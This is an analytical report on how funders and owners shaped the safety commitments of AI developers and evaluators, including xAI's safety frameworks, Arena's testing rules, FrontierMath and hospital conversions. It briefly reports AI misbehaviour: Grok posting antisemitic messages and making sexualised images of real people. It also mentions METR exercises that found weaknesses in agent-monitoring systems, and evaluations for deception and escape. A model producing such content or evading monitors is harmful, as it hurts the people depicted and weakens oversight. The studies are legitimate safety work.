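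OpenAI deserves some credit for telling the government that Anthropic, its rival, should not be designated, and for asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What Google and xAI accepted

Google has not published its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, so outsiders cannot check how other clauses might qualify the phrase "any lawful government purpose".

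Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons, and OpenAI its general ban on military use, before the Pentagon demanded these changes. The demand therefore did not cause those decisions, but it made them harder to reverse. To restore its old rule, either company would now have to renegotiate with the Pentagon, which has shown how it responds to such rules.

xAI is the simplest case. Hegseth announced the department's plans for xAI's Grok model at SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a plan to use it on both classified and unclassified networks. The company reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, and it is not known to have asked for any exclusions. Its contract is not public either.

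The sequence at all four companies was thus different, even though the demand was the same:

| Company | Earlier limit on military use | Response to "any lawful use" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two exclusions, after relaxing others | Refused | Exclusions kept |
| OpenAI | General ban until January 2024, then a ban on weapons | Accepted, with added clauses and technical controls | Earlier limits replaced, mostly by existing law |
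| Google | Exclusion of weapons until February 2025 | Accepted | Exclusion already dropped |
| xAI | None known | Reportedly accepted | No known commitment to lose |

The Pentagon's influence is easier to establish than that of most funders because it put its demands in writing, made them a condition of doing business and stood to benefit from them. Where companies gave up limits during these negotiations, as Anthropic did in 2025, the Pentagon's demands were clearly a cause. It is less clear that the money was a cause, since all four contracts had the same modest ceiling and both OpenAI and Google could have managed without theirs. Government customers can also offer or withhold access, prestige and political goodwill, and a few observers would add that the companies' leaders simply had different convictions.

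### What refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, and the department did not have to spend the full amount. In February 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year, so the contract could have accounted for at most 0.7% of them. In the third quarter, revenue reached $17.0 billion, and a full quarter's share of the contract would have been about 0.15% of that.

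The designation put far more revenue at risk than the loss of the contract. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they stood in full. Even a loss of $2 billion would have been about a seventh of its annual sales at February's rate, or twenty times the most the contract could bring in each year. The company was seeking urgent protection, so it had reason to stress the danger, but its customers were clearly worried. More than a hundred contacted it with questions, and one partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

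Anthropic's sales grew quickly, and its May funding round and November listing both went ahead while the section 4713 designation was in force. The designation may still have done harm, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without it. Judge Lin's injunction had also lifted the broadest measures within a month, but Anthropic could not have known in February that a court would do this.

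Anthropic did lose the Pentagon as a customer. Vincent (2026) reported on 11 September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department was close to finishing the switch and had begun using other advanced models tuned for military work. Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using its Mythos model in April, and the company discussed further cooperation with the White House that month. The government's need for Anthropic's product probably softened the consequences of the company's refusal.

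Anthropic kept its two exclusions when it expected to lose a customer and perhaps billions in sales, so they have been tested in a way that its promise to pause never was. But keeping them was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would have been, since Anthropic could still train new models and sell them to almost everyone else. It would have found a similar demand from Amazon or Google far harder to refuse, because it depends on their computing power.

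## xAI and the loss of its public benefit status

xAI could accept the Pentagon's terms easily because it had no known limits on military use to give up. It had once taken on a legal duty to benefit society, but it dropped this within 15 months of its founding, and for about a year hardly anyone noticed.

Musk founded xAI with 11 AI researchers. *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business portal SilverFlume, dates the company's formation to 9 March 2023. Late that year, Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation.

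xAI's stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report on its public impact. This required more openness than Delaware law, which does not require a public report. But Quartz reports that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, so it may have had to publish only one report.

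### Why nobody outside could object

A Nevada company can end its benefit status by amending its articles of incorporation. The amendment needs shareholder approval, normally by a two-thirds majority, but not the consent of a regulator, a court or the people the company had promised to benefit. While the status lasts, the right to sue over it belongs mainly to shareholders and directors. At xAI, the shareholders and directors were Musk and people who had chosen to invest in his company or work with him.

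Unlike OpenAI, xAI had no charity controlling it, so no attorney general was responsible for asking what would happen to its purpose when it dropped its public benefit status. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a benefit corporation on 5 May 2025, about a year after the change.

### Four kinds of money, one person in control

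xAI raised $6 billion from venture capital firms and other investors in May 2024. On 28 March 2025 it took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. That summer it borrowed $5 billion and raised about as much again by selling shares. It raised another $20 billion in January 2026, which brought its total funding to $42.1 billion, according to the recruitment site Simplify.

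SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI entirely with shares on 2 February 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX listed on the stock market on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The AI business has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI, the name in its *Terms of Service* (2026).

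Unlike shareholders, lenders have no vote, but their contracts can restrict what a company does, and they can demand early repayment if it breaks the terms. The SpaceX group as a whole owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026, according to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). No lender is known to have set terms about AI safety.

Musk kept control of the companies through these deals. SpaceX accounted for both mergers as transactions between companies under common control. Holders of its Class B shares have ten votes per share and elect a majority of the board, and Musk holds enough shares to choose the other directors too. SpaceX has no body comparable to Anthropic's trust to guard its mission.

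Most of the co-founders of xAI, the company that built Grok, left between February and late March 2026. SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX had not told investors about these departures. SpaceX had also left out Musk's remark in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC, which owned no SpaceX shares, was worried about the value of the business, but turnover on that scale also makes it harder for a company to maintain its safety practices.

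### Four versions of a safety framework

In May 2024, around the time it dropped its public benefit status, xAI promised with other developers at a summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. It published a draft on 10 February (xAI, 2025) and another ten days later (xAI, 2025). Both drafts applied only to models "not currently in development", so they did not cover Grok 3, which xAI released that month.

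Most of the limits in the drafts were placeholders. For a test of practical virology, xAI wrote the limit as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The best models of the time scored 35.4% on this test, and expert virologists scored 22.1%. A real limit of 15% would have required safeguards to stop a leading model answering many questions it could get right. xAI accepted that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the limits.

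xAI had promised an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed when 10 May passed without one. xAI (2025) published the final text on 20 August, 102 days late. It revised the framework again in December and in June 2026.

| | February 2025 drafts | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
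|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Musk and private investors | The same, after the merger with X | The same | Subsidiary of the listed SpaceX |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Placeholder limits, mostly on public tests | Must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Unchanged | No published number |
| Lying under pressure | Placeholder, such as under 50% | Under 1 in 2 | Unchanged | No published number |
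| Response to an imminent catastrophe | xAI "would" alert the authorities and shut the system down if necessary | It "may" do so | It "may" do so | It "may" shut the system down, and will report incidents where the law requires |
| Staff who report breaches | Anonymous reporting, with protection from retaliation | Unchanged | Unchanged | No stated protection |

The August version improved in some ways, since it covered existing models and had two actual limits. xAI also said it had worked with outside experts to identify the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons, such as obtaining restricted materials, and that it used automatic filters to block conversations about those steps.

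The limits were weak. xAI measured the 1-in-20 rate on a private set of questions, so outsiders could not repeat the test. For honesty it used MASK, a public test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. xAI also left out limits it had proposed in February on how much a model values power and how strongly it resists changes to its values. That left the honesty limit as the only numerical one related to loss of control.

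xAI (2025) rewrote the framework on 30 December to comply with California's SB 53. It adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, where its own had started at more than 100 deaths. It also added regular audits and a review of test results before release. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. That is a small sum for a company worth $250 billion, but it gave an outsider some power over the framework for the first time.

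The June 2026 version took effect 18 days after SpaceX listed. It followed a European code of practice and made several rules stricter (xAI, 2026). xAI would now release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable, whereas before it had only promised to "balance various factors". It had previously relied on Grok's ordinary refusals to prevent cyberattacks, because its models were less skilled than human professionals. It now acknowledged that such models could give attackers meaningful help, and added filters and monitoring. Its security plans also took account of thieves backed by governments, not just private ones.

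But xAI no longer published its numerical limits. It referred to tiers of risk without defining the boundaries between them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed one. The company may still use numerical limits internally, but it weakened its public commitment on dangerous capabilities even as it made the surrounding procedure more thorough.

### Grok on X

xAI gives the social network an important part in its account of how it keeps Grok safe. Anyone can see and criticise what Grok posts on X, and staff watch these exchanges and respond quickly. In 2025 the company called this "an accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. It also maintained that its models naturally tend to refuse malicious requests, even without special training, and that the exact ways in which people might lose control of AI are speculative. Its stated mission is to understand the universe through AI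 that seeks the truth.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update, which it said had been live for 16 hours. Public scrutiny revealed the problem, as the company would have predicted, but only after Grok had spread the messages to a large audience. Testing the update before release could have revealed the problem privately.

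The second failure lasted much longer. In May 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) mentioned a recent report that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. Around the turn of 2026, X users were using Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI first restricted image editing on X to paying subscribers, and only later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

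xAI had thus had more than seven months' public warning. Monitoring can show managers that a product is causing harm, but it does not make them change the product, and nothing in the framework obliged them to in this case. The framework's numerical limits covered weapons and lying. xAI issued its December version while the images were spreading, and devoted it mainly to catastrophes. The episode therefore says little about whether the weapons filters work, but it does show that the company's general promise of a rapid response was unreliable.

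Two lawsuits suggest that staff had seen the dangers. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok, claims that xAI fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns, including that Grok might spread information about weapons of mass destruction. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reports that he left in September 2025. A month earlier, xAI had restated its promise to protect staff who reported breaches of the framework. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now heads an AI safety think tank. He sued three days before SpaceX listed, and three weeks later the new framework omitted the promise to protect staff. There is no evidence that his case led to the omission.

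In the other suit, the state of New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over sexual images of real children. The state alleges that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). Neither case has reached a judgment.

### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX had to describe these problems to sell shares. In its prospectus, it told investors that Grok has modes, including "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice, that are "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs" (PC Gamer, *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*). *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reported that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, some of which could come from complaints about Grok's sexualised images. The reserve covers the whole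 group and equals about 0.7% of what SpaceX raised by listing.

The company also acknowledged allegations about "content representing children in sexualized contexts". It warned that inquiries could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

Companies list many risks in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over those they leave out, so these warnings are not a forecast. Nor are they a safety commitment, because SpaceX told investors that the modes might be expensive but did not promise to remove them. Musk had said in March 2026 that Grok's image generator should allow whatever an R-rated film allows. The listing made the cost of Grok's failures more visible, which gives shareholders a reason to want fewer failures, but shareholders cannot outvote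 Musk. SpaceX did launch Grok 4.7 in September with changes that *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) described as safety improvements.

### Weak from the start

The best evidence that funding affected xAI's commitments is the timing of two changes. xAI dropped its public benefit status at about the time it raised $6 billion, and it stopped publishing its numerical limits within three weeks of SpaceX's listing.

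Investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but none is known to have asked for one, and Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation. The listing is a more plausible cause of the second change, because a listed company that misses a published safety limit gives its shareholders grounds to sue. But xAI was also rewriting the whole document to follow the European code, which could also explain the change. California's law does not explain the missing numbers, because xAI had kept them in the version it wrote to comply with that law.

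Funding cannot explain most of the weakness of xAI's safety commitments, because that weakness predates most of the funding. When xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it was still a benefit corporation and had not yet raised $1 billion from outside investors. It advertised the chatbot as willing to answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems refused. xAI also wrote its first safety framework, which contained no binding limits, before either merger.

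xAI's investors, unlike OpenAI's, put money into a company whose founder already made the decisions and continued to make them after every deal. He had little need to weaken safety commitments to satisfy funders, because the company had made so few that would cost them anything. The clearest improvements, in December 2025 and June 2026, came when xAI rewrote its framework to meet rules set by governments.

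## Research groups and evaluators that changed funders

Smaller AI organisations have changed funders too. Some build models and release them for others to study. Others test the large developers' models, and their main commitment is to stay independent of those developers.

### Open release and secrecy

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who organised on the chat platform Discord and trained language models on donated computing. OpenAI was then selling access to GPT-3 without releasing the model, and the volunteers wanted other researchers to have models they could examine. They released several models and the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, but they would not release a model that was more capable than the best existing ones or larger than any before it.

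In 2023 the group became a nonprofit institute because its members' full-time jobs limited what they could achieve. According to The Decoder, its funders included the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design software company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Shiv Purohit, its head of engineering, told The NonProfit Times that becoming a nonprofit had allowed it to take money from companies.

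EleutherAI kept its norm of open release. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, warned a US Senate forum about a "trend of secrecy and privatization" (Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*). EleutherAI still coordinates its research on a public Discord server. Open release lets people who download a model's weights retrain it to remove its safeguards, so EleutherAI also develops protections meant to survive such retraining.

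The new donors had little reason to object to any of this. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, Stability AI released open models of its own, and CoreWeave and Lambda rent out the computing power needed to run them. EleutherAI kept its norm after taking corporate funding, but no funder is known to have pressed it to change.

Connor Leahy, who had led EleutherAI, took the opposite approach to publication at Conjecture, an AI safety company he co-founded with venture capital in 2022. Its founders thought serious safety research would almost certainly also turn up ways to make models more capable. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) therefore set rules for infohazards, or information that could do harm if it spread.

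Conjecture classed each project as secret, private or public. Each secret or private project had a document listing everyone who knew about it, and Leahy, as coordinator, had access to all of these projects. Every project member and the coordinator had to agree before a project could move from secret to private. Every member, and a strong majority of the trusted outsiders they consulted, had to agree before anything from a private project could be published.

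Conjecture's staff were to admit that its secrecy policy existed if asked directly, but ideally outsiders would not even know how many secret projects there were. The commitment was therefore almost impossible to check in 2022, and it remains so in 2026. Secrecy also suited a company with investors, because hiding a way to improve AI models keeps it from competitors as well as from reckless developers. The founders' fears explain the policy better than their funding does, since safety researchers helped to shape it and no investor is known to have asked for it, though venture capital gave Conjecture no reason to relax it.

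The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It relied mainly on Allen's money, and later his estate's, until August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip maker Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years (GeekWire). The NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, partly as equipment and other infrastructure.

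Before the award, Ai2 already released the weights, training data and code for its OLMo language models. NSF said the new money was for a "fully open suite of advanced AI models" for American scientists. The funders are therefore paying for openness, and Ai2 would fail to deliver the project if it closed the models. Nvidia also gains if more laboratories run AI on its chips. The award strengthens Ai2's publication norm while the project lasts, but a later funder could want something else.

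None of these norms disadvantaged the new funders, and some helped them. An evaluator's independence, however, can conflict with what a developer wants when it pays for a test. The developer may want to see the result first, decide whether anyone else sees it, or get a good score, and an independent evaluator has to limit at least some of these.

### LMArena and the companies it ranks

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 with grants and donations. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, using a statistical method similar to the one used for chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means users are expected to prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

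In April 2025 the researchers turned the project into a company, LMArena, now called Arena. They promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". LMArena had not settled on a business model but expected AI developers to want its evaluation services. The next month it raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025).

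Critics challenged its neutrality almost at once. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under false names. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of them appeared less often than expected.

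"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that developers could test several versions of an unreleased model, see the scores privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because every score includes some luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher score from two identical copies will overstate the model's true score by about 6 points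 on average, and the highest from 27 copies by about 20.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. That is true, but the models were identical, and the researchers' point was that luck alone had moved one copy past four competitors. LMArena's better argument was that new votes arrive after a model's release, so the luck gradually averages out. It estimated the initial gain at about 11 points for a developer that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

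LMArena was also right to criticise a simulation in the study that produced much larger gains. The size of those gains depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied, and the paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

New votes do not remove the advantage if users really prefer one version. In a second experiment, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. LMArena approves of testing that helps a developer find the version people like best. The critics fear that developers will learn to please the site's voters without making their models better at anything else.

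Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model on questions and answers from the site. Raising the share of this data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI model, so the result does not show what human voters would do. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its rankings closely match the site's. That match might not hold for a model trained on the site's data, so the experiment is stronger evidence that there is a risk of overfitting than of how large that risk is.

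The largest developers also had the most data to learn from. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena said that the study undercounted open models and that they made up 40.9% of the leaderboard. The study counted models with fully open code and data separately, and adding these brings its total for open models to 38.6%, which is closer to LMArena's figure.

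LMArena denied favouring anyone. It pointed out that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that every developer could use it, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. The study found no academic laboratory testing unreleased models in early 2025. Even if every developer can use the policy, it can still favour companies with dozens of versions to test.

These practices began when grants and donations were paying for the site, so venture capital did not cause them. But the company's later income made them harder to change. In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analysis based on users' votes. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, all of which have models on its leaderboard (Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding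 Round*). The service was bringing in $30 million a year by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so a dissatisfied developer could cut its spending quickly.

The table compares the critics' five recommendations with the company's rules of 30 April 2026, which appear in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in April 2026 | Adopted? |
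|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers receive results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model | No |
| Limit the number of versions under private test, for example to three at a time | Multiple versions, subject only to the site's capacity | No |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportions | No such rule | No |
| Show models in the way that makes rankings most certain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, but more for new and leading ones | Partly |
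| List all retired models | Public list | Yes |

Arena adopted the recommendation that required it to tell the public more, and rejected the two that would have most directly restricted its customers. It also added other protections. It marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule is broader than the one Arena promised in 2025, which applied only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, but it no longer specifies the number of new votes, which the 2025 promise set at 2,000. A developer that launches a model early on the site must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public.

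Arena has kept its promise to explain changes, which it records in its public *Leaderboard Changelog*. In October 2026, these included a new method for scoring how reliably models run computer commands. Nothing suggests that a customer asked Arena to preserve private testing, which it had defended before it had a paid service. But ending private testing now would take a useful service away from the companies that provide Arena's income, whereas publishing a list of retired models barely affects them.

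### FrontierMath and access to the answers

Epoch AI, the institute whose work on training costs appeared earlier, faced a similar conflict over a single project. It is a nonprofit that depends mainly on donations, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. The public learned about the arrangement in stages:

- In November 2024, Epoch AI announced the test without naming OpenAI.
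- On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, when other leading models scored under 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had supported the test.
- In January 2025, after a contractor complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, Epoch AI explained who owned the problems and who could see them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train models on the material (*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*).

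The set of 50 problems was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the result accurately but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on that set. Fifty problems would be enough to check a jump of this size, because a model with a true score of 25% would solve about 12, give or take six, while a model at 2% would solve about one.

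No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The disclosure failure is easier to establish, and it was partly caused by OpenAI's contract, which required Epoch AI to get permission before publicly naming its funder. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI did not agree until shortly before it presented o3. Fortune (2025) reported Besiroglu's apology.

The contract that came with OpenAI's funding limited what Epoch AI could tell the mathematicians, but it does not explain why many were unaware that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI was free to tell them that, but did not do so systematically. According to The Decoder, most had assumed that only Epoch AI would use their problems.

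Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It now publishes a list of its larger donors and contracts. OpenAI paid for two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also paid for work. Epoch AI says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner. It also invests some of its funds in AI and chip companies, so it may gain financially if the industry does well.

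Disclosure did OpenAI little harm once the arrangement was public. OpenAI supported holding back solutions, even though this meant it received less for its money. It also benefited from the restriction, because a high score is weaker evidence when the developer has already seen the answers. OpenAI kept ownership of the original problems, and Epoch AI still needed its written permission to share them with anyone else, but Epoch AI could use them to test any company's models and publish the results.

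### Refusing developers' money, or charging for the work

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, avoids taking any payment from those developers. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. In its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to publish what it found. It asked people not to describe those tests as audits.

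METR has since made its funding rules stricter. In an earlier appeal for donations, its founder, Barnes, said METR would accept gifts from developers' employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works for a frontier AI company. This ruled out a group of wealthy potential donors who understood its work. METR also gave up donations that could have helped it recruit researchers, which Barnes had described as hard while AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

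Other donors more than made up for it. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute.

Groups that rely on donations can still be connected to the industry through their donors. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, gave Epoch AI $600,000 in 2025, and METR receives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances. A rule about employees does not cover donors who own shares, though these donors may not want to influence the results.

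METR also depends on developers for access to models, which donors cannot supply. Developers let it use their models for free, which Barnes listed among its conflicts of interest, and it needs their permission to study unreleased systems. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. According to METR, the companies could decide which confidential evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions. This arrangement is much better than the early confidentiality agreements, though a company could still refuse to take part next time.

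Companies have kept giving METR access even though it publishes unwelcome findings. In March 2026 it reported weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, after a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat them. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. These studies bring developers some bad publicity, but they also expose weaknesses that developers want to find before someone exploits them.

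Apollo Research tests models for deception and other signs that they might escape human control. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that developers should pay evaluators a fair market price, as in established industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's result, and grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in its evaluation.

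Two months after publishing these rules, Apollo Research announced that it was changing from a nonprofit project to a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It had mentioned the possibility of changing since 2023. The new company bought the project's intellectual property at a price assessed by an outside firm, and raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. It planned to sell software that monitors AI agents as they write code.

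The table compares how the four evaluators deal with developers' money.

| | Payment from developers it evaluates | Venture investors | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Yes | Yes | Same testing rules for every developer |
| Epoch AI | Yes, for some projects | No | Discloses sponsors and their access to data |
| METR | No, but accepts free use of models | No | No donations from frontier companies' employees |
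| Apollo Research | Yes, at market prices | Yes, since its change of legal form | No payment by result, and no investment from companies it evaluates |

Apollo Research reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first to hold the seat. If the board grows to six, it will have two such directors. Mission directors can raise objections and give outsiders some assurance, but the other directors outnumber them two to one on a board of either size.

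Apollo Research's new business could create a conflict of interest that the rules it published before the change do not address. It intends to sell monitoring software first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, and some of these could be developers whose models it evaluates. A critical evaluation could then put a much larger software contract at risk. The published ban would not apply to such a developer, because it would be neither an investor nor a donor. Apollo Research has a separate team for its products, which may help, and it has not reported losing a customer over an evaluation.

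## Evidence from hospitals and mission-controlled companies

There are few AI cases, and none has a comparison group, since nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if it had stayed a charity. Researchers have better evidence on other organisations that changed owner. US hospitals are especially useful because many began as charities and later became for-profit. David Cutler, a Harvard economist, and Jill Horwitz counted 330 such conversions between 1970 and 1995, about 7% of the country's nonprofit hospitals. State attorneys general have to rule on some of these conversions, as they did on OpenAI's.

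### Hospitals that became for-profit

New owners can raise a hospital's profits by cutting things that patients can't easily judge, such as staffing. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) tested this idea in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, which studied hospitals that became for-profit and others that switched the opposite way. They examined patients' survival and what Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid for each hospital stay.

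Picone and colleagues found that one to two years after hospitals became for-profit, patient mortality had increased, profitability had risen markedly and staffing had fallen. Quality declined much less after that. They found no similar decline at hospitals that moved from for-profit to government or nonprofit ownership. Any change of owner can disrupt a hospital, but if disruption alone had caused the extra deaths, they should have appeared after both kinds of switch.

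Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) reached a more reassuring result with newer data. They compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not, looking at the two years before and after each conversion and excluding the conversion year. Total profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 at the others, according to Becker’s Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. The researchers found no effect on mortality or on measures of how well staff followed good practice (HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014)). The converting hospitals did not start avoiding poor patients either. Jha concluded that people who want better hospital care should regard the for-profit question as "a distraction".

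The two results may differ because they cover different periods. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* points out that most of the earlier data came from the 1990s. The hospitals may also have increased their profits in different ways. In the earlier research, profits rose as staffing fell. In the later conversions, most of the hospitals joined larger groups, which can bargain for cheaper equipment and supplies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals that switch to for-profit status do not harm patient care*. An owner who saves on supplies has less need to cut nurses. The length of follow-up does not explain the difference, because both results cover the first two years, when Picone and colleagues found the most harm.

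Many of the later hospitals had also been struggling as nonprofits, so their patients might have done worse even without a conversion. Research on nursing homes has a similar problem. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports that some measures of quality fell after homes in the United States and Sweden became for-profit. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved, but they had started improving before the switch, so the new ownership cannot have been the only cause.

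### What researchers could measure

Deaths are easy to count, and Medicare's records cover millions of patients, but other kinds of harm are harder to detect. Joynt said only that quality had not suffered "in the ways that we could measure quality". Some hospitals that became for-profit had more pneumonia complications but no more deaths during patients' stays.

Staff may notice problems that death rates do not reveal. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing levels, compared with 54% at nonprofits. However, it compared different hospitals, so it does not show what happens when a hospital changes owner.

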